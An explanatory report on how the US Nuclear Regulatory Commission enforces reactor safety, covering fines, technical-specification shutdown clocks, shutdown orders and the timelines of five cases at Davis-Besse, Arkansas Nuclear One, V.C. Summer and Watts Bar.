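Few reactor cases end in a fine. The NRC proposed no fines against reactor licensees in 2024 and, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026), none in 2025, though reactor licensees had received a significant number in 2020 and 2021. The 12 fines it proposed against others in 2025 totaled $203,400, slightly more than the base fine for one Level III violation at a reactor.

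The NRC took 73 escalated actions in 2024. The main breakdown in its report lists 18 for operating reactors, all of them notices without fines. Seven of these went to reactor licensees, four for White findings and three for Level III violations, so the other 11 presumably went to individuals. Another chart in the same report lists 19 for reactors.

In 2025, 23 of the 71 escalated actions concerned reactors. The NRC's public list includes seven of them: five notices for White findings, one notice for a Level III violation and the Quad Cities order. If the NRC followed the 2024 pattern, most of the rest were notices to individuals. The NRC also reported two escalated security actions at power plants that year, and it does not publish details of most security cases.

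The number of reactor actions has fallen unevenly over the longer term. It was 38 in both 2014 and 2015, dropped to 12 in 2018 and rose to 33 in 2020 before falling again. In fiscal years 2023 to 2025, the NRC cited no reactor licensee for a Level I or II violation and issued no notices for Yellow or Red findings.

The NRC sees a high share of notices without fines as a good sign, because it suggests that most licensees find and correct their own violations. For reactors, this is weak evidence, because the policy normally rules out fines for White findings. Four of the seven notices to reactor licensees in 2024 were for White findings and would probably have come without a fine whatever the licensee had done. Only the other three, which were Level III cases, are evidence of how well licensees found and corrected their violations.

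## How can a reactor be stopped before the process ends?

A reactor can shut down within seconds of a fault, and the NRC can order one to close within days of learning about a danger. Neither step has to wait for the NRC to assign a finding its color grade. The NRC says its grading rules do not relieve a licensee of its duty to follow its technical specifications.

### Automatic shutdown

Instruments track conditions such as the reactor's power, pressure and temperature. If a reading passes a preset limit, the protection system inserts the control rods, which absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction within a few seconds. Operators can also trigger this rapid shutdown, called a scram, by hand.

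*Technical specifications*, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the preset values to trigger automatic action early enough to correct the problem before the reactor reaches a safety limit. Safety limits protect the physical barriers that hold in radioactive material. If the reactor passes one, the licensee must shut it down and may not restart it until the NRC agrees.

The protection system responds only to what its instruments measure. The worn relay in the invented generator case would not have caused a scram, because a standby generator that can't start has no effect on a reactor that is running normally. Another part of the technical specifications covers faults like that.

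### Technical specifications and their clocks

A "limiting condition for operation" is the lowest level of equipment performance that allows safe operation. Plants must have one for each of the following:

- control room instruments that detect serious deterioration of the cooling system's boundary;
- conditions that the plant's accident analysis takes for granted;
- equipment that the plant mainly relies on to limit an accident;
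- anything else that experience or risk analysis has shown to be important to safety.

When a plant falls below one of these levels, the licensee must either shut down or follow the remedy in its specifications. The remedy usually comes with a time limit. The NRC publishes standard specifications for the main reactor designs, and in the Westinghouse version, NRC's *Completion Times* explains the clock with an example in which one pump is out of action. If operators declared the pump inoperable at noon on 1 March, the deadlines would be:

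| Required step | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the pump | 7 days | Noon on 8 March |
| If that fails, stop the chain reaction and hold the plant hot | 6 hours after the repair deadline | 6 p.m. on 8 March |
| Cool the plant down | 36 hours after the repair deadline | Midnight at the end of 9 March |

The plant would therefore be shut down and cold within eight and a half days, without any decision by the NRC. The six hours give operators time to lower the power gradually instead of scramming the reactor. If mechanics fix the pump during those hours, the operators can stop the shutdown.

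The limits are tighter when more than one thing is wrong. Suppose pump B fails at noon on 5 March, while pump A is still broken. The example has no provision for two broken pumps, so the specifications' default rule applies. According to the NRC, operators must start shutting down within one hour and stop the chain reaction within seven hours. If mechanics repair pump A within a few hours, the plant can keep running, but the deadline for pump B is noon on 9 March, one day after pump A's original deadline, rather than a full seven days after pump B failed. Without this restriction, a plant could run for weeks with one pump or the other always broken.

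Some plants are allowed to calculate a longer limit from their risk models. In the example, this could extend the seven days to at most 30. The licensee must recalculate the limit when the plant's condition changes, and must do so within 12 hours if the change was unplanned. Even 30 days is less than an eighth of the NRC's 255-day goal for deciding a finding's color.

The main weakness is that the clock normally starts when a senior licensed operator determines that the plant has fallen below the limit, so it does not run while a fault is hidden. In the generator case, the relay could have failed up to 60 days before the test that revealed it, and the plant could have run lawfully on its schedule throughout. The specifications reduce this problem by requiring regular tests, but a test reveals only the faults it is designed to find. If the seven-day limit had applied to the generator, the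 two-day repair would have met it, and the plant would not have shut down.

### How an inspector's question can start the clock

Equipment is "operable" if it can do its specified job. The NRC's model definition from 1980 also covers what the equipment depends on, such as electrical power, cooling water, lubrication and instruments. A pump that is running smoothly can therefore be inoperable because of a problem with one of these.

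Suppose a resident inspector notices missing bolts on the supports of a cooling-water pipe. The pump it feeds works normally, but the inspector asks whether the pipe would survive the earthquake the plant was designed to withstand. The licensee must then decide whether the pump is operable, even if the inspector hasn't proved a violation or estimated the risk. If engineers can show that the remaining bolts are strong enough, the plant keeps running while mechanics replace the missing ones. If they can't, the senior operator declares the pump inoperable, perhaps on the same day, and the time limit for restoring it or shutting down the reactor begins. The NRC may then spend months deciding whether the missing bolts warrant a color-coded safety rating.

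This is probably the quickest way for an inspector's observation to stop a reactor. However, the licensee makes the decision, and a shutdown is expensive. NRC inspectors check samples of these decisions and can challenge them, and a licensee that wrongly treats equipment as operable may be violating its license. If the NRC and the licensee disagree, the NRC has to persuade the licensee or use its legal powers.

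The NRC can also waive a shutdown that the specifications require. If a repair will take a few hours longer than the limit allows, the licensee can ask for a notice of enforcement discretion, in which the NRC agrees not to enforce the limit for a short, fixed period. The licensee can make the request by telephone because the time limit is already running. The NRC can still take enforcement action over whatever caused the fault.

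The case for such waivers is that a shutdown carries some risk, because it changes conditions throughout the plant and may require the equipment that already lacks a backup. This is a good reason to let mechanics complete a nearly finished repair. But the NRC has to decide quickly, and most of its information comes from a licensee that wants to keep the reactor running.

### Calls and special inspections

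When the NRC believes that a plant should stop and the specifications do not settle the matter, its staff usually start by trying to resolve the problem with the plant's managers. *Nuclear Regulation* (1987), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, describes the process. If the managers do not agree to act, the NRC can issue an order to show cause, which requires the licensee to explain why the plant should not shut down. Some licensees closed their plants at that point instead of waiting for a shutdown order.

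After an equipment failure or operator error causes an event, NRC staff quickly assess how serious it was and use the result to decide whether to send a special inspection team, or a larger team for a more serious event. This assessment is separate from the SDP and is not designed to produce a color, so inspectors can start work at the plant before anyone has identified a performance deficiency.

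These teams gather facts and do not have to stop the plant, because the event has often already done so. In December 1985, a loss of power to a control system shut down the Rancho Seco plant in California. By February 1986, according to GAO, an NRC team had traced the incident to design weaknesses that the licensee and NRC staff had largely known about for years. As of May 1987, the NRC had not authorized a restart.

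### Confirmatory action letters and San Onofre

If the licensee agrees to keep the reactor shut down or take other steps, the NRC can record the agreement in a confirmatory action letter. In April 1987, the NRC told GAO that it had issued roughly 150 to 200 of these letters to operating reactors since the start of 1981. The letters were not legally enforceable, but the NRC reported no problem with compliance, because licensees knew that an order could quickly follow.

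San Onofre, a plant on the California coast run by Southern California Edison, is the best-known recent example. In each of its steam generators, hot, radioactive water from the reactor flowed through thousands of thin tubes and boiled clean water outside them. On 31 January 2012 a tube in Unit 3 began to leak, and operators shut the reactor down the same day. Unit 2 was already closed for refueling and inspection. Engineers found unexpected wear in the tubes of both units, although Edison had replaced the steam generators only about one to two years earlier.

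The NRC sent an augmented inspection team in March. On 27 March, 56 days after the leak, it issued a confirmatory action letter recording Edison's commitment to keep both reactors shut until it had dealt with the causes and the NRC had agreed to a restart. Neither reactor ran again, and Edison announced on 7 June 2013 that it would close the plant for good. The NRC first proposed a color for the Unit 3 problem in September 2013, almost 20 months after the reactor was shut down, when it sent Edison a preliminary White finding.

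The letter worked at San Onofre partly because Edison had little reason to resist it. The company could hardly restart reactors with badly worn tubes before it knew why they had worn. A letter is less useful when the licensee believes its plant is safe to run.

### Immediately effective orders

An order does not need the licensee's agreement. Under *Orders* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the NRC can modify, suspend or revoke a license because of a violation, a potentially hazardous condition or other sufficient facts. The commissioners can issue an order, and so can senior staff, including the executive director for operations and the heads of the offices for reactor regulation and enforcement. They don't have to put the plant in Column 5 of the Action Matrix first, because the NRC's assessment rules do not restrict its other legal powers.

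The NRC can order a licensee to shut down a reactor immediately, before any hearing, if public health, safety or the public interest requires it, or if the violation was willful. The NRC must give its reasons, and the licensee normally has 20 days to answer under oath and demand a hearing.

The licensee can also ask the hearing's presiding officer to lift the order's immediate effect. It must present evidence that the NRC acted on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". NRC staff have five days to respond and must persuade the presiding officer that adequate evidence supports both the order and the need for immediate effect. The NRC spelled out these burdens in *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015).

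The procedure strongly favors keeping the reactor shut. The presiding officer cannot suspend the order while considering the challenge. Even if the licensee wins, the reactor stays shut until the commissioners review the decision. The NRC can also ask to postpone the full hearing for good cause, as long as the delay doesn't violate the licensee's right to due process.

This arrangement makes sense when an unnecessary shutdown costs money but delaying a needed one could damage a core. But the licensee bears the cost of an NRC mistake, possibly for months, so NRC managers have reason to be sure of their facts before they sign. The rule also requires the NRC to follow its separate backfitting rules if an order would impose a new requirement that counts as a "backfit" of an existing plant, unless the licensee consents.

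### Peach Bottom, 1987

On 24 March 1987 the NRC's regional office received information that operators at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania had been sleeping in the control room. Seven days later the agency ordered the plant to shut down. Unit 3 had 36 hours to do so, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). Unit 2 was already shut down for refueling and had to stay shut down.

The NRC initially found that one or more of the control room staff had periodically slept or been inattentive for at least five months, especially on the night shift. Shift supervisors and plant managers either knew or should have known. Victor Stello, the NRC's executive director for operations, signed the order. In a passage quoted in *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* (Lochbaum, 2018), he wrote that he could not find reasonable assurance that the licensee would run the plant safely. He concluded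 that continued operation was an immediate threat to the public. The order took effect as soon as the NRC issued it, as the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission noted that August.

| Date | Event | Days after the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March 1987 | The NRC receives the information | 0 |
| 31 March 1987 | The NRC orders the shutdown | 7 |
| 9 December 1987 | Investigators send their report to NRC staff | 260 |
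| August 1988 | The NRC proposes fines | About 500 |
| 22 May 1989 | Unit 2's shutdown ends | 790 |
| 11 December 1989 | Unit 3's shutdown ends | 993 |

The NRC was ready to stop the reactor almost 500 days before it proposed a penalty. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) explains that staff acted after confirming the information early in the investigation, without waiting for it to be completed. Enforcement conferences with the operators followed in spring 1988. The Los Angeles Times article *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million* reported that the fine proposed for the company was the largest in the agency's history. The NRC also proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for each of 33 operators.

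The NRC's speed depended on someone coming forward. Operators had been sleeping for at least five months before the NRC found out, at least 20 times as long as the week it then took to act. The evidence was also easy to understand. NRC staff could establish that operators had been asleep without running a risk model or agreeing on how to read a flowchart.

Restarting took much longer than stopping. The company replaced managers from the shift level up to the chief executive, hiring about half of the new ones from outside. In April 1989, the commissioners voted 3–0 to lift the order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

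Twenty years later the NRC handled a similar allegation at the same plant differently. On 27 March 2007 it received an allegation that security guards were sleeping in the room where they waited to respond to intruders. It wrote to the owner 34 days later, and the owner replied that the guards were attentive. NRC inspectors reached the same conclusion in August. In September a television station broadcast videos of sleeping guards. A guard had already brought some of the videos to the security managers' attention. The NRC issued a White finding on 12 February 2008, 322 days after the allegation, and did not order a shutdown or impose a fine.

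Lochbaum, who wrote about both cases for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit group active on nuclear safety, argues that they involved the same problem and that the NRC regulated too heavily in one and too lightly in the other. The comparison is not quite fair, because control room operators run the reactor, while guards in a ready room respond only to an attack. The NRC also concluded that the plant's security had remained adequate overall. But the second case is good evidence that informal inquiries work badly when the licensee's answer is wrong, because the NRC asked the right question within five weeks and still lost months.

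### How often has the NRC ordered a shutdown?

Published counts disagree. GAO reported in 1987 that the agency had shut down five operating plants in 25 years, a period that includes the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission. In 2004 GAO's later *Nuclear Regulation* report found only one enforcement order closing an operating plant in the NRC's 28-year history, the one at Peach Bottom. But there were at least two earlier sets of shutdown orders:

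| Date | Reactors | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March 1979 | Beaver Valley 1, FitzPatrick, Maine Yankee, Surry 1 and 2 | An error in calculating whether pipes could withstand an earthquake |
| July 1983 | Five reactors | Possible cracks in large cooling pipes |
| 31 March 1987 | Peach Bottom 2 and 3 | Operators asleep on duty |

GAO's 2004 figure probably covers only orders that punish or correct a licensee's violations, which would exclude the 1979 and 1983 orders because they dealt with design and materials. Across all three sets, the NRC ordered that 12 reactors close or stay closed, and at least one was already shut. It also suspended Diablo Canyon 1's low-power license in 1981 over earthquake design, but that reactor had not yet entered commercial service. Peach Bottom appears to be the last running power reactor that the NRC ordered to shut down.

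The 1979 orders show that a technical problem can lead to action as quickly as a scandal can. NRC staff spent 10 to 13 March reviewing new calculations at the Boston offices of Stone & Webster, the engineering firm responsible for the error. The NRC found stresses above the allowable limits in several pipes at Beaver Valley. It issued all five orders on the last day of the review, before the firm had finished recalculating the other plants' pipes.

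### Do licensees act first?

The NRC told GAO in 1987 that it seldom needed to order a shutdown because licensees generally closed their plants voluntarily once they understood how serious a problem was. Good evidence supports this. GAO examined five plants with long records of safety problems, and licensees shut down four of them, either after a serious event or because they judged conditions unsafe. GAO's 1997 *Nuclear Regulation* report found that the troubled Millstone and Salem plants also closed without an order in the 1990s.

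*No More Fukushimas; No More Fort Calhouns*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, lists 52 occasions on which a US reactor stayed shut for more than a year to restore its safety margins. Even if the 12 reactors in the table of orders account for 12 of these outages, the other 40 began without an order.

Some of these decisions were not entirely voluntary. A licensee that expects an order has good reason to close first, since it avoids a public finding that its plant is dangerous and keeps more control over the timing. The threat of an order can therefore lead to a closure without appearing in the count. The NRC's account of confirmatory action letters supports this, because it attributes licensees' compliance partly to the prospect of an order.

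Some licensees also refuse to shut down when asked. In the 1983 case, the operators of the five reactors had turned down every one of the NRC's repeated requests to shut down, according to an anonymous source in NZPA's *N-reactors must close*. The commissioners then ordered the reactors to close for inspection within 30 days. The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel orders 5 A-reactors shut for faults in pipes* reports that at least 11 other reactors had already experienced potentially dangerous cracking. At Davis-Besse in 2001, the NRC drafted a shutdown order but settled for a later shutdown date than it had first wanted.

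The larger problem is that licensees often act late. In 1979 the NRC recommended that Davis-Besse install another pump to supply water to its steam generators. The licensee agreed five years later. In June 1985, before it had installed the pump, equipment failures and operator errors disabled the existing supply. The NRC admitted to Congress that it had waited too long. The licensee "acted first" because the NRC never ordered a shutdown, but the plant closed only after the failure that the new pump was meant to prevent. Many of the 52 long outages probably followed a similar decline, since a plant that needs more than a year to restore its safety margins has usually had problems for some time.

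Stopping a reactor early is difficult partly because the NRC has no agreed threshold for doing so. When Congress asked the commissioners in 1986 what would count as an undue risk, Commissioner James Asselstine said the agency should have closed Davis-Besse before the 1985 failure. The chairman, Nunzio Palladino, saw no undue risk, because plants had the equipment, staff and procedures to cope. GAO recommended written guidelines for shutdown decisions in 1987 and again in 2004.

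The NRC (2004) rejected the idea, replying that its existing rules settled the vast majority of cases, that plants had shut down "numerous times" under them, and that its most senior managers would decide the unusual cases. This is a reasonable defense for broken equipment, because the technical specifications set a deadline for each important item, but they set none for a licensee whose management is slowly getting worse. In that case, the date of a shutdown depends on when the licensee or the NRC's managers decide that the plant has become too dangerous to run.

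## How long did the whole path take in actual cases?

The NRC has time goals for most stages of its process, but they don't cover the gaps between stages or the time before anyone recognizes a fault. Five cases at four plants show how long the whole path can take. The corrosion at Davis-Besse and a fatal accident at Arkansas Nuclear One both led to years of extra oversight. The other three are White findings. The NRC settled one of them late, in 2023, and the other two in December 2025 and March 2026.

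The times below count from discovery, the day on which equipment visibly failed or someone recognized the problem. Anything earlier counts as a warning.

### Davis-Besse

The reactor vessel at Davis-Besse in Ohio has a removable steel lid, called the vessel head, with metal nozzles through which the control rods pass. The cooling water inside contains boric acid, which corrodes carbon steel if it leaks out. Some nozzles had cracked, and water was seeping onto the head.

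The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had several warnings. Nuclear Engineering International reported that workers had to clean the air coolers in the containment building nine times in 1999, after several years of not having to clean them. The deposits contained boric acid and corrosion products, but FirstEnergy attributed their reddish-brown color to rust from the coolers themselves. During a refueling shutdown in 2000, plant staff showed the NRC's resident inspector a photograph, later reproduced in GAO (2004), of rust and boric acid on the vessel head.

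Neither the company nor the NRC traced these signs to their source. FirstEnergy later acknowledged that its staff had noticed each problem but not recognized what they meant together. The photograph was probably easy to dismiss because small boric acid leaks were common at reactors of this type, and a stained vessel head could look like a cleaning problem unless the viewer connected it with the dirty coolers. The inspector's observation therefore never became a finding that the NRC could grade.

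A second opportunity came in August 2001. Other plants had found cracked nozzles, and the NRC asked any plant that had not yet checked its nozzles to shut down and inspect them by 31 December, according to Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002). FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its scheduled refueling shutdown at the end of March 2002. According to the anti-nuclear group NIRS, NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant sooner, but the agency shelved it and let the reactor run until 16 February. That was 47 days after the date the NRC had requested and about six weeks before FirstEnergy's planned shutdown.

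On 7 March, during the delayed inspection, FirstEnergy found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the vessel head, GAO reported. The acid had eaten through 165 mm of carbon steel. Only a stainless steel lining 6.35 mm thick still held in the cooling water at that spot, according to Nuclear Engineering International. If the lining had burst while the reactor was running, water would have poured out of the cooling system.

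According to the trade magazine ENR, the NRC's Inspector General, who investigates the agency independently, reported on 30 December 2002 that staff had allowed the delay largely because they worried about what a shutdown would cost FirstEnergy. Nine days later, the chairman, Meserve (2003), replied for all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, accepting one of the five findings in part and calling the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading".

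This dispute concerns 47 days, while the photograph dates from almost two years before the shutdown. The NRC would have saved far more time by following up the photograph in 2000 than by issuing the order in 2001. But the last weeks were probably the most dangerous, because the cavity was at its deepest. The staff who shelved the order did not know about the cavity. They were weighing the risk of cracked nozzles, and they did not have the written shutdown guidelines that GAO later recommended.

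The NRC moved quickly once it knew about the damage. An NRC inspection team started work on 12 March, five days after the discovery. The agency also recorded FirstEnergy's commitments in a confirmatory action letter and set up a special panel to oversee the repairs and decide whether the plant was ready to restart.

The formal verdict took much longer. The NRC proposed a Red finding in February 2003 and made it final that May, about 15 months after the discovery. It allowed the reactor to restart in March 2004 and proposed a fine of $5.45 million in April 2005, 37 months after the discovery. Part of the fine was for inaccurate information that FirstEnergy had given the agency. The special panel finished its work later in 2005. The reactor stayed shut until the NRC was satisfied with the repairs, so the delays in the finding and the fine did not expose the public to danger from the damaged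 vessel head.

### Arkansas Nuclear One

On 31 March 2013, workers at Arkansas Nuclear One were moving the stator, a part of Unit 1's main generator that weighs more than 500 tons. A temporary lifting frame collapsed and the stator fell, killing one worker and injuring eight. Unit 1 was already shut down for refueling, but its fuel still needed cooling. The unit lost outside power for about six days, and backup diesel generators kept the cooling pumps running. The impact also triggered an emergency shutdown of Unit 2, which had been at full power.

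The falling stator broke a water pipe, and water reached rooms that the plant's flood barriers should have protected. Inspectors who followed this up also found that the plant was poorly protected against flooding in general.

| Date | Event | Time after the accident |
|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | The stator falls | – |
| August 2013 | Unit 1 returns to service, about three months after Unit 2 | 4 months |
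| March 2014 | The NRC proposes Red for Unit 1 and Yellow for Unit 2 | 12 months |
| June 2014 | The NRC settles on Yellow for both units | 15 months |
| January 2015 | The NRC issues Yellow findings for flood protection | 22 months |
| March 2015 | Both units enter Column 4 of the Action Matrix | 23 months |
| June 2016 | The NRC issues a confirmatory action letter | 3 years 3 months |
| June 2018 | Both units return to normal oversight | 5 years 3 months |

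The first Yellow findings took about 15 months, and only the last three months came after the preliminary letter. The 90-day measure that the NRC used at the time did not count almost all of the delay. Under today's 255-day goal, the findings would have been more than six months late.

Most of the five years were spent proving that the plant had improved. The licensee had to work out why its performance had declined, the NRC carried out its large Column 4 inspection in early 2016, and inspectors then checked the promised improvements one group at a time. The two units spent a little over three years in Column 4. Beyond Nuclear gives Unit 1 an average column of 1.56 for late 2000 to 2023, and the time in Column 4 would account for about three-quarters of the difference between that average and a perfect 1.00.

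The delay in grading the accident put nobody at further risk, because the lift was a single job and the frame was already wrecked. By contrast, gaps in the flood barriers had gone unnoticed for years, and the NRC learned of them only because a falling stator happened to break a pipe. Both reactors also ran for nearly all of the Column 4 period, so the public had to rely on the NRC's extra inspections while the licensee fixed the wider problems.

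### V.C. Summer's backup generator

V.C. Summer in South Carolina has two emergency diesel generators, A and B. On 2 November 2022, operators were running a 24-hour test of generator A when fuel began to leak from a pipe. The leak grew over several hours, and operators stopped the engine after about six. A crack had spread 140 degrees around the pipe, inside its screw thread. Mechanics replaced the cracked section the same day.

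The piping had cracked before. According to the NRC's *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Station* (2023), a fuel line on generator A ruptured in October 2003, and staff found hairline cracks on both generators in 2014. In March 2020 they found a cracked fitting on generator A and replaced it without writing a report. A few days later they found a crack in a pipe they had just installed. Each time they replaced the part and, at most, watched for more leaks. They twice blamed damage from earlier maintenance but did not ask whether the piping was too easily damaged.

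The long gaps between failures made the pattern harder to see. A backup generator rarely runs for more than 100 hours a year, so 19 years used up only a small part of its expected operating life.

The NRC numbered the case EA-23-093. It took 414 days to reach a final color, which was 159 days over the goal:

| Date | Event | Days after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2022 | The pipe leaks and mechanics repair it | 0 |
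| 15 July 2023 | The 255-day goal passes | 255 |
| 14 August 2023 | The NRC publishes an apparent violation | 285 |
| 4 October 2023 | The NRC proposes a Yellow finding | 336 |
| 31 October 2023 | The licensee submits a new analysis | 363 |
| 13 November 2023 | The two sides hold a regulatory conference | 376 |
| 21 December 2023 | The NRC issues a final White finding and a notice of violation | 414 |

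The case was already late when the NRC first told the public what the licensee might have done wrong. NRC records show that the agency had not identified a clear performance deficiency before 10 January 2023. Even if the count had started that day, the case would have taken 345 days.

**Why Yellow became White.** The NRC's analyst estimated that the failure had raised the core damage frequency by 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ a year, well inside the Yellow band. Fires accounted for about 96% of the increase. The analyst assumed that the generator could not have run for 24 hours at any time in the 162 days before the repair, and divided that period into six intervals according to how long the engine would have run before failing.

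The analyst then changed the main assumptions one at a time. All four alternatives gave higher results, between 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and 5.8 × 10⁻⁵, and all were Yellow. None of the four tests covered the point that later mattered most, which was that in a real emergency the generator would have run for about six hours before the pipe failed. In that time it could have powered a pump that removed heat from the reactor, which would have given operators longer to set up portable equipment afterwards. The licensee was still working on the calculation when the NRC finished its estimate, and the analyst noted that credit for the portable equipment might lower the risk.

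The licensee, Dominion Energy, submitted the finished calculation 27 days after the preliminary letter. In its final letter, also titled *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Station* (2023), the NRC agreed that the calculation was realistic and lowered the finding's color to White.

This is the kind of case the industry needed to support its argument that accuracy can require extra time, because important evidence arrived on day 363, more than 100 days after the 255-day goal had passed, and changed the result. But it does not show that the NRC needed to miss the goal, since the delay came while the NRC was defining the deficiency, before it had given the licensee a preliminary color to challenge. Once it had done so, the NRC needed only 78 days to receive the new evidence, hold the conference and reach a decision. If the preliminary letter had gone out on day 165, as the NRC's interim goals intend,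 the same exchange would have ended on day 243.

The NRC's records do not make clear exactly when it closed the case. The plant was back under normal oversight in the NRC's assessment for 2024, according to Blythewood Online's *NRC to hold open house to discuss VC Summer's safety*, so the case lasted at most 790 days.

The November 2022 repair made the generator usable again but kept the same threaded piping design. Dominion also fitted a new section of pipe to generator B to extend its life. According to the NRC's *Part 21* notice, Dominion determined on the day the NRC issued the final color that the generator's manufacturer had never properly documented why threaded pipe was acceptable there. Dominion planned a permanent modification for early 2024, more than a year after the failure.

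### Watts Bar's loudspeakers

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) runs Watts Bar, a two-reactor plant in Tennessee that uses loudspeakers to tell workers to evacuate in an emergency. TVA tested 162 of the loudspeakers in February 2013 and found that 33 did not work. The number that were inaudible or did not work rose to 76 in September 2018, 96 in early 2019 and 117 in June 2023, or 72% of the total.

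TVA's own staff measured this fault four times. The NRC's *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant, Units 1 and 2* (2025) describes how they responded. In 2018 they decided that the volume was set too low but that the speakers still counted as working. In 2019 they left the repairs for future work orders, although one report noted that the group responsible no longer had anyone trained to adjust the volume. In 2023 they arranged for security guards to walk around and warn people. The NRC later judged this inadequate because guards would have other duties during an armed attack.

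The plant's procedure suggested using temporary speakers or another way to reach people if, for example, more than 25% of the speakers failed. TVA began prioritizing the repairs only in June 2025, after NRC inspectors reviewed the test records and pointed out what the failures meant for an evacuation. The NRC dates the violation from February 2019, so it lasted more than six years.

Grading the finding was simple by comparison. The NRC's emergency planning rules give an almost identical example of a White finding, in which more than 25% of the speakers in occupied areas are out of service for over seven days with no adequate substitute. TVA accepted the result at the exit meeting on 25 September 2025, 95 days after it opened its own full review of the test records, and declined to submit more evidence or attend a conference.

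Even so, the final letter took another 81 days. A federal government shutdown accounts for 43 of them. The letter is dated 15 December 2025, day 176, and collecting managers' signatures seems to have taken the last 12 days.

On 11 May 2026, 147 days after the final letter, TVA told the NRC that it was ready for the supplemental inspection. The NRC's *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant* (2026) shows that TVA's internal review in March found that staff had not completed several corrective actions as written. In May an employee's report called one response "a plan for a plan". Some speakers in Unit 1's containment building still needed reinstalling in late April.

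The NRC's inspector arrived three weeks after TVA declared itself ready and finished on 4 June. By then TVA had repaired and retested the speakers, and the NRC closed the finding that day, 347 days after TVA opened its review.

At Watts Bar, the regulator gave the finding its final color months before the repairs were complete. The fault lasted longer than any other part of the process, even though workers could have heard it for themselves. It mainly endangered people at the plant, who might not have heard an order to leave.

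### V.C. Summer's feedwater pump

The most recent case is another equipment failure at V.C. Summer. The plant has an emergency pump that supplies water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The pump runs on steam, so it can work when the plant has no electricity. A safety device stops the pump's turbine if it spins too fast. On 19 August 2025, the device stopped the turbine during a routine test, although its speed was normal. Wear had reduced the overlap between two of the device's parts to 0.011 inches, when it should be at least 0.030 inches.

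The plant rebuilt the device in 2006 after a similar failure in 2005. Staff intended to inspect it whenever they overhauled the turbine but never put the job in the maintenance schedule, according to the NRC's *Virgil C. Summer* inspection report. They tested the device at each refueling, and it always passed.

The NRC's *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Plant* (2026) lists three missed opportunities to notice the omission: a 2011 turbine overhaul, a 2014 review of an NRC notice about this type of device, and an unexpected trip in March 2025. The plant gave the trip too low a priority to require an investigation, and the pump failed its test 168 days later.

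The NRC issued a final White finding and a notice of violation on 2 March 2026, according to the NRC's *2026 Reactor Actions* (2026). That was day 195, despite the government shutdown. The licensee replaced the device the same month and declared itself ready for inspection on 14 May. The NRC closed the finding on 2 June, day 287.

But the plant did not return to Column 1, because the NRC had found another maintenance problem. Dominion Energy's *Response to Apparent Violation* records that the NRC proposed a second White finding about the same pump on 31 March. The NRC issued another White finding on 29 June, presumably for that problem. Judging by the case number, inspectors found the second problem in the last quarter of 2025, while the NRC was still grading the first. The licensee's own review of the first failure found that the overhaul instructions had left out other parts of the pump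 too, so repairing the worn device had not dealt with the cause.

### The five cases compared

| Case | Warnings before discovery | Made safe after discovery | Preliminary color | Final color | Penalty | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse vessel head (Red) | 2–3 years | Reactor already shut | 1 year | 15 months | 37 months (fine) | About 3 years |
| Arkansas Nuclear One accident (Yellow) | Little or none | About a week | 1 year | 15 months | 15 months (notice) | 5 years 3 months |
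| V.C. Summer generator (White) | 19 years | Same day | 336 days | 414 days | 414 days (notice) | By day 790 |
| Watts Bar loudspeakers (White) | 12 years | 10–11 months | 95 days | 176 days | 176 days (notice) | 347 days |
| V.C. Summer pump (White) | 5½ months | Probably days | – | 195 days | 195 days (notice) | 287 days |

The pump's repair time is an estimate. The reactor kept running after the failed test, and its technical specifications would have required a shutdown if the pump had stayed out of service for long.

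The last step in grading, from a preliminary to a final color, varied little in length. It took the NRC 78 days for V.C. Summer's generator, 81 for Watts Bar, and about three months for both Davis-Besse and Arkansas Nuclear One. For a diesel generator at Waterford in Louisiana, it took 57 days, going by the dates in Entergy's *Reply to a Notice of Violation, EAF-RIV-2025-0090* (2025). Conferences and new evidence did not change the length much. Six-month and 15-month cases differed almost entirely in how long the NRC needed to establish what had gone wrong and how serious it might be.

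In both cases, the licensee accounted for more of the time it took to close the White finding than the NRC did. TVA took 147 days to say it was ready for the supplemental inspection, and the NRC finished inspecting 24 days later. V.C. Summer's licensee took 73 days, and the NRC finished 19 days later. The NRC's goal allows 180 days for this last step.

### Which delays left people at risk?

In four of the five cases, the longest stage came before discovery, which was also when the fault was most dangerous. Davis-Besse ran for perhaps three years with acid on its vessel head. For up to 162 days, V.C. Summer's generator could not have completed a 24-hour run, and its piping had been prone to cracking for much longer. Watts Bar went more than six years without a reliable way to order an evacuation. In some cases, though, the length of this stage overstates the danger. The overspeed device on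 V.C. Summer's pump went 19 years without maintenance but worked for most of that time.

Arkansas Nuclear One is the exception. Its longest stage was the four years between the first Yellow findings and the return to normal oversight.

At Davis-Besse, Watts Bar and V.C. Summer, the evidence was already in the plant's records, and an NRC inspector had seen the photograph at Davis-Besse. The staff who recorded the warnings treated each one as needing only a small repair. More inspectors might have shortened some of these delays, but a shortage of observations was not the main problem.

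After discovery, the slow process usually delayed the NRC's decision on the finding but not the repair. V.C. Summer's generator was working again 414 days before the NRC settled the finding's color rating. The time limits for repairs in the plant's technical specifications help explain this. Of the five cases, repairs took longest at Watts Bar, where the faulty equipment was loudspeakers, which do not appear to have any such limit.

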